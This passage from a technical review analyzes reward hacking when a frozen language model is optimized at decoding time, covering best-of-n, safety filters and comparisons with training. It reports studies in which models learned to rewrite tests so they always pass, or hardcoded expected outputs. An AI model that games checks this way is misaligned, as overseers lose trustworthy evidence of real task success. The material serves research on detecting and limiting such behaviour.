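$$\frac{p_\lambda(y)}{p(y)} = \frac{e^{\lambda r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\lambda r}\right]} \;\le\; e^{\lambda (r_{\max} - r_{\min})}.$$

The limit therefore depends on the steering strength $\lambda$ and the range of the reward. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and mistakenly gives 1 to a one-in-a-million bad output and 0 to everything else:

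| Strength λ | Limit on amplification | Probability of the bad output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Best-of-n would need about 1.5 million samples to return the bad output 77% of the time. That cost is a kind of protection, because nobody draws so many samples by accident. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 means changing one number, and methods that steer each token or denoising step don't pay for the stronger setting with more samples. (They only approximate the tilted distribution, so their actual amplification may be higher or lower than the table shows.)

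The sampling method can restore a limit on this amplification. Khalaf and colleagues approximate the tilted distribution with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. By the same argument as for best-of-n, the chance of a bad output is at most $p$ times the average number of candidates.

If the reward has no upper limit and the developer doesn't clip the scores, the amplification has no upper limit either. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output that the frozen model can produce, however rare it was. For a language model sampled without cutoffs, that could be almost any string, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Restricting each step to the 20 most likely tokens, as Deng and Raffel did, rules out many strings. But it can still allow a text of 20 tokens that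 each had a 1% chance, which has a base probability of $10^{-40}$.

Penalizing improbable outputs doesn't necessarily restore a limit on how far decoding can amplify a rare bad one. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximizing reward plus a log-probability term still tends to settle on a single action. With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat, a one-in-a-million output loses only 1.4 points. If the reward model overrates that output by more than 1.4 points, the decoder can return it every time. The tilted distribution avoids this at moderate strengths because it remains random.

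### A safety filter followed by best-of-n

The guarantee for best-of-n is reassuring when bad outputs are very rare, so a developer might try to make them so with a filter. The system draws $N$ outputs, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze how this can fail. They define safety hacking as returning an output that passes the filter but is unsafe.

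They divide the failure into two parts. Contamination is the share of unsafe outputs that the filter lets through. Amplification is the further increase in that share when the system selects by reward. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time leaves little contamination, but the reward model may give its highest scores to the few unsafe outputs it misses.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of all draws is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe output. The system then returns an unsafe output with probability

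$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-N\varepsilon}.$$

In this worst case of the best-of-n bound, the failure becomes more likely than not at about $1/\varepsilon$ samples and about 95% likely at $3/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, that means 1,000 and 3,000 samples.

Average accuracy is a poor indicator of this risk. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that has only two outputs, one safe and one unsafe. Both pass the filter, and the unsafe one scores higher by a margin that can be arbitrarily small. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so they can be tiny while a large enough $N$ still makes an unsafe output almost certain.

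Unsafe outputs don't have to beat every safe one. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same for unsafe draws. Safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if there are thresholds $t_N$ such that

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty.$$

In words, as $N$ grows, one can raise a score threshold so that the expected number of safe candidates above it falls to zero while that of unsafe candidates grows without limit. The unsafe outputs then have the heavier upper tail. This can happen even if they score lower on average, as long as the reward model's errors vary more on unsafe text than on safe text.

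A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows how much the tails of the reward model's errors matter. Of all draws, 39% were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe outputs had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. When the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe outputs and 1.0 on unsafe ones, the unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. With the same filter and contamination but a standard deviation of 0.2 for both, the share fell to zero by 32 samples.

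### Tests with real filters and reward models

For an experiment with a language model, Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers, and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, stood in for true safety. The rates below leave out cases in which the filter rejected every candidate:

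| Selection | Unsafe answers returned |
| --- | --- |
| One sample, filter only | 9.1% |
| Best of 256 with Beaver | 13.4% |
| Best of 256 with Skywork-Reward-V2 | 6.8% |

An unsafe answer can be selected because no safe candidate passed the filter or because it outscored the safe ones. With 256 samples, the first case accounted for 1.6 percentage points under both reward models, and the second for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Both reward models ranked the same answers after the same filter, so the difference came from the ranking.

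The increase with Beaver is about 1.5-fold, far below the limit of 256. A repeat with another filter, ShieldGemma, suggests why. Its published rates imply that both safe and unsafe candidates passed the filter on only about 39% of the prompts for which anything passed, and that an unsafe one was selected in 35% of those cases. On most of the other prompts, none of the 256 draws was an unsafe answer that passed the filter, so selection had nothing to amplify.

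With ShieldGemma, the unsafe share of accepted responses rose from 12.1% with one sample to 14.8% with 256. This understates the change for users because it excludes prompts where the filter rejected every candidate. Those fell from 14% of prompts to 1%, since extra samples gave the system more chances to find a response the filter would accept. If those refusals count as safe, the share of all prompts that received an unsafe response rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

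These rates come from hostile prompts, so ordinary use should produce fewer unsafe answers. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and some answers it labels unsafe may be harmless. Still, the comparison between Beaver and Skywork shows that a developer can't judge this kind of system by testing the filter alone.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety more reliably. They studied a frozen model that turns camera images and instructions into simulated robot movements. A second simulation, with errors they had deliberately added, predicted the result of each candidate movement. They then checked the selected movements in the original, error-free simulation.

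In one test, a filter discarded every movement that the faulty simulation predicted to be unsafe, and the system chose the remaining one with the most progress on the task. When predicted object positions were off by about 10 centimeters, the system chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75, using the same saved situations. Some of the rise may have come from situations in which none of the first 5 candidates passed the filter, because the 5-candidate count excluded them.

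Searching more widely still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks, without the strict filter, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, averaged over three kinds of simulation error. An error-free simulation would have reduced it to 4.5%. But the effect varied widely between tasks. In one that involved placing a banana, the violation rate rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, though Khattar and colleagues ran only ten attempts per setting and chose to highlight this task because the effect was strong.

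### Limiting amplification after the filter

Wachi and colleagues also analyze selection rules that don't always return the top-scoring candidate. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the outputs that pass the filter. Choosing among those outputs at random would return an unsafe one with probability $\kappa$. For any other rule, let $C$ be its average amplification, relative to random choice, over the outputs it returns. They prove that

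$$\left|P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

Keeping $C$ small is called coverage control. The bound doesn't depend on $N$, so drawing more samples can't make it worse. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 5$, the chance of an unsafe output is at most 21%.

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, adapts one that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for selection without a safety filter. It clips the rewards to a range of width $R$ and gives each accepted output the weight

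$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a cutoff, not a steering strength, and is set so that the weights average 1. The method picks an output with probability proportional to its weight, so several good candidates share the probability that best-of-n would give to one. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice more random.

No weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta$, which also limits $C$. With $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 5, so the unsafe share can't exceed $5\kappa$. This is a simpler guarantee of the same kind as a quantilizer's. For $\kappa = 1\%$ it is 5%, much tighter than the 21% from the general bound.

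In the simulation where best-of-n almost always chose unsafe outputs, this method with $\beta = 1$ kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample count. With $\beta = 0.02$, which allows weights up to 201, the share reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

Coverage control doesn't separate safe accepted outputs from unsafe ones. In the language-model experiment, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe before any selection by reward, and limiting amplification doesn't remove them. It also limits helpful selection. With the Skywork reward model, which tended to rank safe answers higher, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. A developer who doesn't know whether the reward model favors safe or unsafe answers may accept this higher rate to avoid the worst case, but getting well below 9% would take a better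 filter or a reward model that reliably ranks unsafe answers last.

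## Comparison with training the weights

A developer can use a reward model either to select answers from a frozen model or to train the model's weights. If freezing the weights reduced reward hacking, selection should give better answers than training when both raise the proxy reward by the same amount. The most careful comparison found little difference.

### Quality at the same proxy score

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a standard algorithm that samples answers, scores them, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The gold score again rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold scores:

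$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The best-of-n curve does so at 4 times, so the decline after the peak is more gradual with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach its peak.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. Best-of-n might therefore suit a cautious team slightly better, though training might be preferable if the team could locate the peak. These results don't show a large advantage for keeping the weights frozen, but the experiment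 used GPT-3-era models and a gold reward model in place of human judges.

There is a simple reason to expect this similarity. Let $r(u)$ again be the average true reward at proxy percentile $u$. Best-of-n makes high percentiles more common but leaves the mix of outputs within each percentile unchanged. Ideal KL-limited training does the same, because its solution is the tilted distribution, which weights outputs only by their proxy reward. In both cases the expected true reward is

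$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, w(u)\, du,$$

and only the weighting $w(u)$ differs. If the reward model gives its highest scores to bad answers, both methods will favor them. Real training departs from this ideal because an update that favors one answer also affects others, which may explain the remaining differences between the curves.

According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n approaches the solution of KL-limited training in the limit if rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold.

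The reward model's training data may matter more than the choice of method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of human comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the second term is 6.4 nats, so this limit stops rising at about 1,600 samples per answer. Their model treats the quality of each response as independent, whereas real reward models generalize between similar responses. But the predicted square-root shape fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, both for best-of-n and for tilting the base distribution.

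### Why KL divergence can't compare the methods

Training can raise the KL divergence without affecting the reward, as Gao and colleagues warned. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the original model is equally likely to write "cannot" or "can't". If training happens to make the model always write "can't", the divergence grows by $20 \ln 2$, or 13.9 nats, with no effect on quality. Best-of-n would need about 2.9 million samples per answer to reach the same divergence, and it would use all of them to select for a higher proxy reward.

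*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often won more comparisons than reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence from the original model. This makes best-of-n an efficient way to improve answers while staying close to that model, but it doesn't imply that best-of-n is less prone to reward hacking at a given proxy score.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence during training didn't solve the problem either. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

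### A rare output at equal KL divergence

Freezing the weights looks much better when the danger is a very rare output, because best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely, while a limit on KL divergence alone gives no such protection. If the base probability of a bad event is $q$ and a policy raises it to $a$ without changing anything else, the divergence is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

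Take an event with a base probability of one in a billion. Setting this expression equal to the divergence of best-of-n gives the highest probability that an unrestricted policy could reach:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Limit with best-of-n | Limit for an unrestricted policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 in 100 million | 8% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million | 31.5% |
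| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 17,000 | 52% |

These are worst cases, and a real training run might never sample the event. PPO can reinforce only what it samples, and a run that samples a million answers from the original model has a 0.1% chance of sampling one that the model gives once in a billion times. But training can reach such an answer in stages. Suppose the bad answer combines three odd features, each appearing independently in 0.1% of answers, and the reward model overrates each one. A few thousand samples will contain every feature several times. Training can make each feature common, and then answers with all three become common too. Best-of-1,000 starts again from the original model for every prompt, so it will usually find an answer with one of the features but almost never one with all three.

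Steering a frozen model with a reward at each step gives up this protection.

Best-of-n also becomes expensive long before it can match heavy training. Reaching a divergence of $K$ nats takes about

$$n \approx e^{K+1}$$

samples for every answer. Going from 10 nats to 20 raises n from 60,000 to 1.3 billion. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the same increase would take only about 40% more steps. A developer also pays for training once, while best-of-n costs more on every prompt.

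Some training methods can favor answers that nobody has scored. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and two conflicting labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A model that splits its probability equally between them has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which no annotator compared with anything. In the paper's experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO and two related methods showed the familiar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, as KL divergence grew. When the limits on divergence were loose, most runs did best within the first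 quarter of the training data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The table above assumed a policy that moves probability to one rare event. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a reward model's errors make such a policy attractive. It models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in the true reward.

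Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ points is $1/x^3$ for large $x$. One output in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward with a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it uses outputs overrated by more than 100,000 points, it can get the same gain by writing them only 0.01% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so the average quality hardly changes. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats, but it can only raise the frequency of the one-in-a-billion outputs to two in a billion.

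When errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, drawing more samples in best-of-n still mostly yields larger errors rather than better outputs. Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff, which resembles best-of-n with many samples. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the accepted outputs become no better on average than unselected ones as the cutoff rises.

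The two reward models tested didn't appear to have this problem. On text from a Llama chat model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, so their tails were light. The researchers also searched for token strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search couldn't cover every string, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

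Light-tailed errors can still cause reward hacking if they depend on quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and it scores all other answers perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet raising the cutoff from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of accepted answers from 0.74 to 0.34, because middling answers with large positive errors make up a larger share of them. (At extreme cutoffs the average rises toward 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to pass.) A frozen model is just as exposed to this kind of error as a trained one.

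### A short list of settings

Freezing the weights and tuning one decoding setting leaves few behaviors to choose from. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study whether such a restriction can make a proxy safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A policy is any rule for choosing outputs, so a frozen model at temperature 0.7 and the same model at 1.0 are different policies.

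"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: one reward gives every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically. This remains true when only policies with close to the best possible proxy reward are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, the paper proves that every true reward has an unhackable proxy outside these two cases.

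In the earlier invented example, temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 had true rewards of 6.6, 7.0 and 6.8. A proxy that scored them 5, 6 and 6 would be unhackable, because it gives 0.7 and 1.0 the same score but never scores a worse setting above a better one. The biased proxy in that example scored them 8.2, 8.0 and 7.2, and it is hackable. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it gives the team no reason to think that its own reward model is one. A finite set of options doesn't make training safe either, even though a model's possible weights also form a finite set because computers store them with limited precision.

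The unhackable proxy also stops being safe if the team can randomly mix temperatures. Using temperature 0.7 for 90% of answers and 0.3 for the rest gives a true reward of 6.96 and a proxy reward of 5.9. Using temperature 1.0 for every answer raises the proxy reward to 6 but lowers the true reward to 6.8.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for the case of just two settings. A proxy can only rank them in the same order as the true reward, rank them in the opposite order, or score them equally, so there is no interesting unhackable proxy. This matters little in practice, because a developer wants a proxy that ranks them correctly.

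Hackable rewards don't always lead to a bad choice. A list of 20 settings contains 190 pairs, and if the proxy reverses the order of just one pair, the rewards are hackable even if the proxy puts the best setting first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition of hackability is too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. For a developer with a short list, it is more useful to know how much the reward model's bias differs between settings.

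### Hacks that stay in the weights

The two approaches differ most after optimization ends. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a file with the test that checks it, and returns both. It can solve the problem, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is based on whether the test passes, and the true reward on whether the answer solves the original problem.

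Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only after Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example answers, a few of which contained cheats. At the end of training, it cheated in 85.0% of its answers at temperature 1 and 96.3% under greedy decoding, almost always by rewriting the test.

No reward model selected those answers, so the cheating came from the weights. Greedy decoding made cheating more common because it had become the most likely response. Sampling at temperature 1 reduced it only slightly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without the examples, cheated about 60% of the time at both settings.

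The cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval programming benchmark did so by cheating. The share rose from 3% before training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for a coding model. The models often wrote the expected results of the visible tests into their code, which was not how they had cheated in training. A language model identified the cheating, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones, so the percentages are approximate.

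A frozen model can still cheat, and selection can make this common on individual problems. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts and cheats in 1%. If a system draws 256 answers and returns one at random from those that pass the test, it returns a cheating answer about 86% of the time. But this has no effect on the next problem, where most passing answers will be honest if the model usually solves it honestly. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the honest success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell during training as cheating became dominant, so there would have been fewer good answers to select even with a better test.

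Freezing a model's weights preserves whatever behavior it has already learned, including reward hacking. If a developer freezes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after this training, decoding starts from a model that usually cheats. The argument that optimizing only decoding adds no lasting exploit is reassuring only if earlier training didn't leave one in the weights.

### Training on selected outputs

Developers often use selected outputs as training data, so that a model learns to produce in one attempt what previously took many. After this training, samples no longer come from the original model. Suppose a student model learns to reproduce the results of best-of-4 exactly. A bad output can then be up to 4 times as likely in the student as in the original model. Another round of best-of-4, sampling from the student, can multiply its probability by up to 4 again. After ten rounds, the output can be up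 to about a million times as likely as in the original model, although each round used only four samples per prompt.

The example answers in *Countdown-Code* came from this kind of selection. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of those, o4-mini had cheated, typically when it couldn't find a solution. The test couldn't remove these answers because they had changed the test itself.

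Fine-tuning on these answers left cheating close to zero at first. Reinforcement learning then raised it sharply in several models that had previously learned to solve the problems honestly, though Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat. In further experiments with smaller models and 2,000 examples, cheating appeared later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

Training can also make later selection less useful. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a decline in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning, and proposes training the model directly for the best result among several samples. This decline is another reason to measure the best n again whenever the model changes.

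Removing every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the test it trained against was as easy to rewrite as before. The model solved about 78% of problems honestly. But finding the cheating examples required an exact check of every answer, which is easy for arithmetic but unavailable for most of the qualities that reward models score.

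## Methods that limit reward hacking at decoding time

A developer who can't check every answer may still be able to check some. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of true rewards to decide how hard to optimize the proxy, an approach they call hedging. Other methods don't require such a sample, but most have a setting that is hard to choose without one. Reward damping limits overshooting in gradient-guided image generation, while the methods below all choose among finished outputs.

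### Hedging

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the frozen model but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It returns answer $i$, whose proxy reward is $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

If four answers score 5.2, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.1, each has a 25% chance of being selected at $\lambda = 0$. The top answer's chance rises to 53% at $\lambda = 1$ and 89% at $\lambda = 3$. For very large $\lambda$, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

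Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, $\mu$. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, samples that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for uniformly distributed proxy rewards, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward. This makes it a substitute for the tilted distribution that takes little compute, but the developer still has to choose $\mu$ well.

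HedgeTune is their algorithm for choosing n, $\lambda$ or $\mu$. The developer collects answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and finds the setting at which slightly more optimization neither raises nor lowers the expected true reward. For best-of-n, with $r(u)$ again the average true reward at percentile $u$, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0.$$

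In the earlier illustration, where $r(u)$ was proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, the solution is $\sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, which matches the peak at 12 or 13 samples. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the answers the method currently returns. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers tend to be better, so raising $\lambda$ helps.

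When Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples or more. With trained proxies, tuning $\lambda$ found the peak in true reward wherever there was one. If selecting by the proxy lowered true reward from the first extra sample, the best choice was $\lambda = 0$, which returns the frozen model's ordinary output.

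A zero slope doesn't guarantee the best setting, because the slope is also zero at troughs and minor peaks. In the earlier counterexample, whose curve turned three times, HedgeTune could stop at the small peak near n = 2 and miss much better results at larger n. A developer could avoid this by plotting the whole curve from the same calibration data.

The larger difficulty is getting true rewards for high-scoring answers. The winner of best-of-1,000 comes from the top 0.1% of the proxy ranking 63% of the time, but 1,000 randomly chosen answers would include only about one from that group. A developer should therefore focus labeling on high-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues had a gold model that could label every answer. For real use, they suggest a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model, but HedgeTune would then find the peak of that model's scores, which would be too high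 for any answers the model overrates.

Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on their simulated robot tasks, with 75 candidates per decision and three kinds of error in the simulation that scored them. The table shows the best result for safe completion among four values of $\lambda$. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%.

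| Error in the scoring simulation | Best-of-75: safe completion | Violations | Soft best-of-75: safe completion | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

The improvements are all in the same direction, but with 600 attempts per setting, none exceeds two standard errors if the attempts are independent. The best $\lambda$ also differed between the three errors, so a developer who didn't know which error was present couldn't have picked the best value in advance.

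### Calibrating several models together

Wang and colleagues extend hedging to a combination of models, which they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP). Each candidate $y$ gets the score

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(y),$$

where $s_i$ is either a reward model's score or a language model's log-probability. The method then picks a candidate much as soft best-of-n does, after a correction for the model that generated the candidates. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights $\omega_i$ on 200 examples with known answers and allowed them to be negative.

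In one test, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial proxy whose accuracy the experimenters could set. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the proxy's fitted weight turned negative, because a proxy that usually picks wrong answers still helps to rule them out. Wang and colleagues note that HedgeTune is essentially the special case in which the generator's weight is fixed and the proxy's can't go below zero, so it would give such a proxy zero weight.

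A negative weight works here because the proxy's ranking is wrong in the same way throughout. No single weight can correct a reward model that ranks most answers correctly and only the top few wrongly, because the weight would have to be positive for most answers and negative for those few.

On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined the log-probabilities of four small language models, using fitted weights, to select among up to 200 candidates generated by one of the models. Accuracy generally rose more steadily with the number of candidates than when they selected by a single model's score or by the unweighted sum. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, the fitted weight was 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, by far the strongest of the four, and close to zero for Gemma itself, so the calibration largely amounted to relying on Phi-3.5-mini's score. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the candidates, no method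 improved much on single samples.

Khattar and colleagues, whose team includes all three developers of SLOP, used the same idea to reweight their robot's safety and progress scores. In one group of five tasks, when the arm responded too strongly, calibrated weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 and cut violations from 6 to 2. Across 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, calibration made both measures worse.

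### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues ask how close a selection method can come to an ideal policy $\pi^*$ when the reward model is imperfect. Part of the answer depends on coverage, which measures how readily the frozen model $p$ produces the ideal policy's answers:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

If 1% of the frozen model's answers are right and the ideal policy samples only from those, every ratio is 100, so $C = 100$. A smaller $C$ means good answers are easier to find.

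Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the frozen model's ordinary answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The $C/n$ term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ term rises because selection can concentrate on the answers with the largest errors. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and all the error falls on the top-scoring $1/n$ of answers, each of these answers can be wrong by $0.01\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.5 for n = 2,500. Best-of-n returns one of these answers about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall can grow at this rate.

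Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of optimization. It aims for the distribution $q$ that maximizes the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right)^{2}\right].$$

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes amplifying rare outputs. In an earlier example, a decoder raised an output's probability from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence was only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50.

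The solution gives each answer a weight that rises linearly above a cutoff. The algorithm draws n answers to estimate the cutoff, then accepts answers with probability proportional to their weights and returns the first one accepted. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. A KL penalty of the same strength gives exponential weights, which allow a factor of up to 22,000. Wachi and colleagues later adapted the linear rule for use after a safety filter.

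For any fixed $\beta$ and enough samples, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on $n$, so drawing more samples can't push quality below the guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality can still fall if it starts above that level. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer seldom knows.

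Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini as the frozen model and 8,192 samples. These are the percentage changes in accuracy relative to sampling from the frozen model without selection, on GSM8K and on math and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark:

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
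| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 |

Pessimism clearly prevented harm with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, about 1 point for GSM8K and 5 or 6 points for MMLU. The comparison also favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples, even where fewer samples would have done better.

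### The dispute over win rate

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average true reward, even with an ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026) question this measure in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They instead use win rate, the probability that a selected answer beats an ordinary one from the frozen model, with ties counted as half. They argue that people usually supply comparisons between answers, so there may be no meaningful true score to average.

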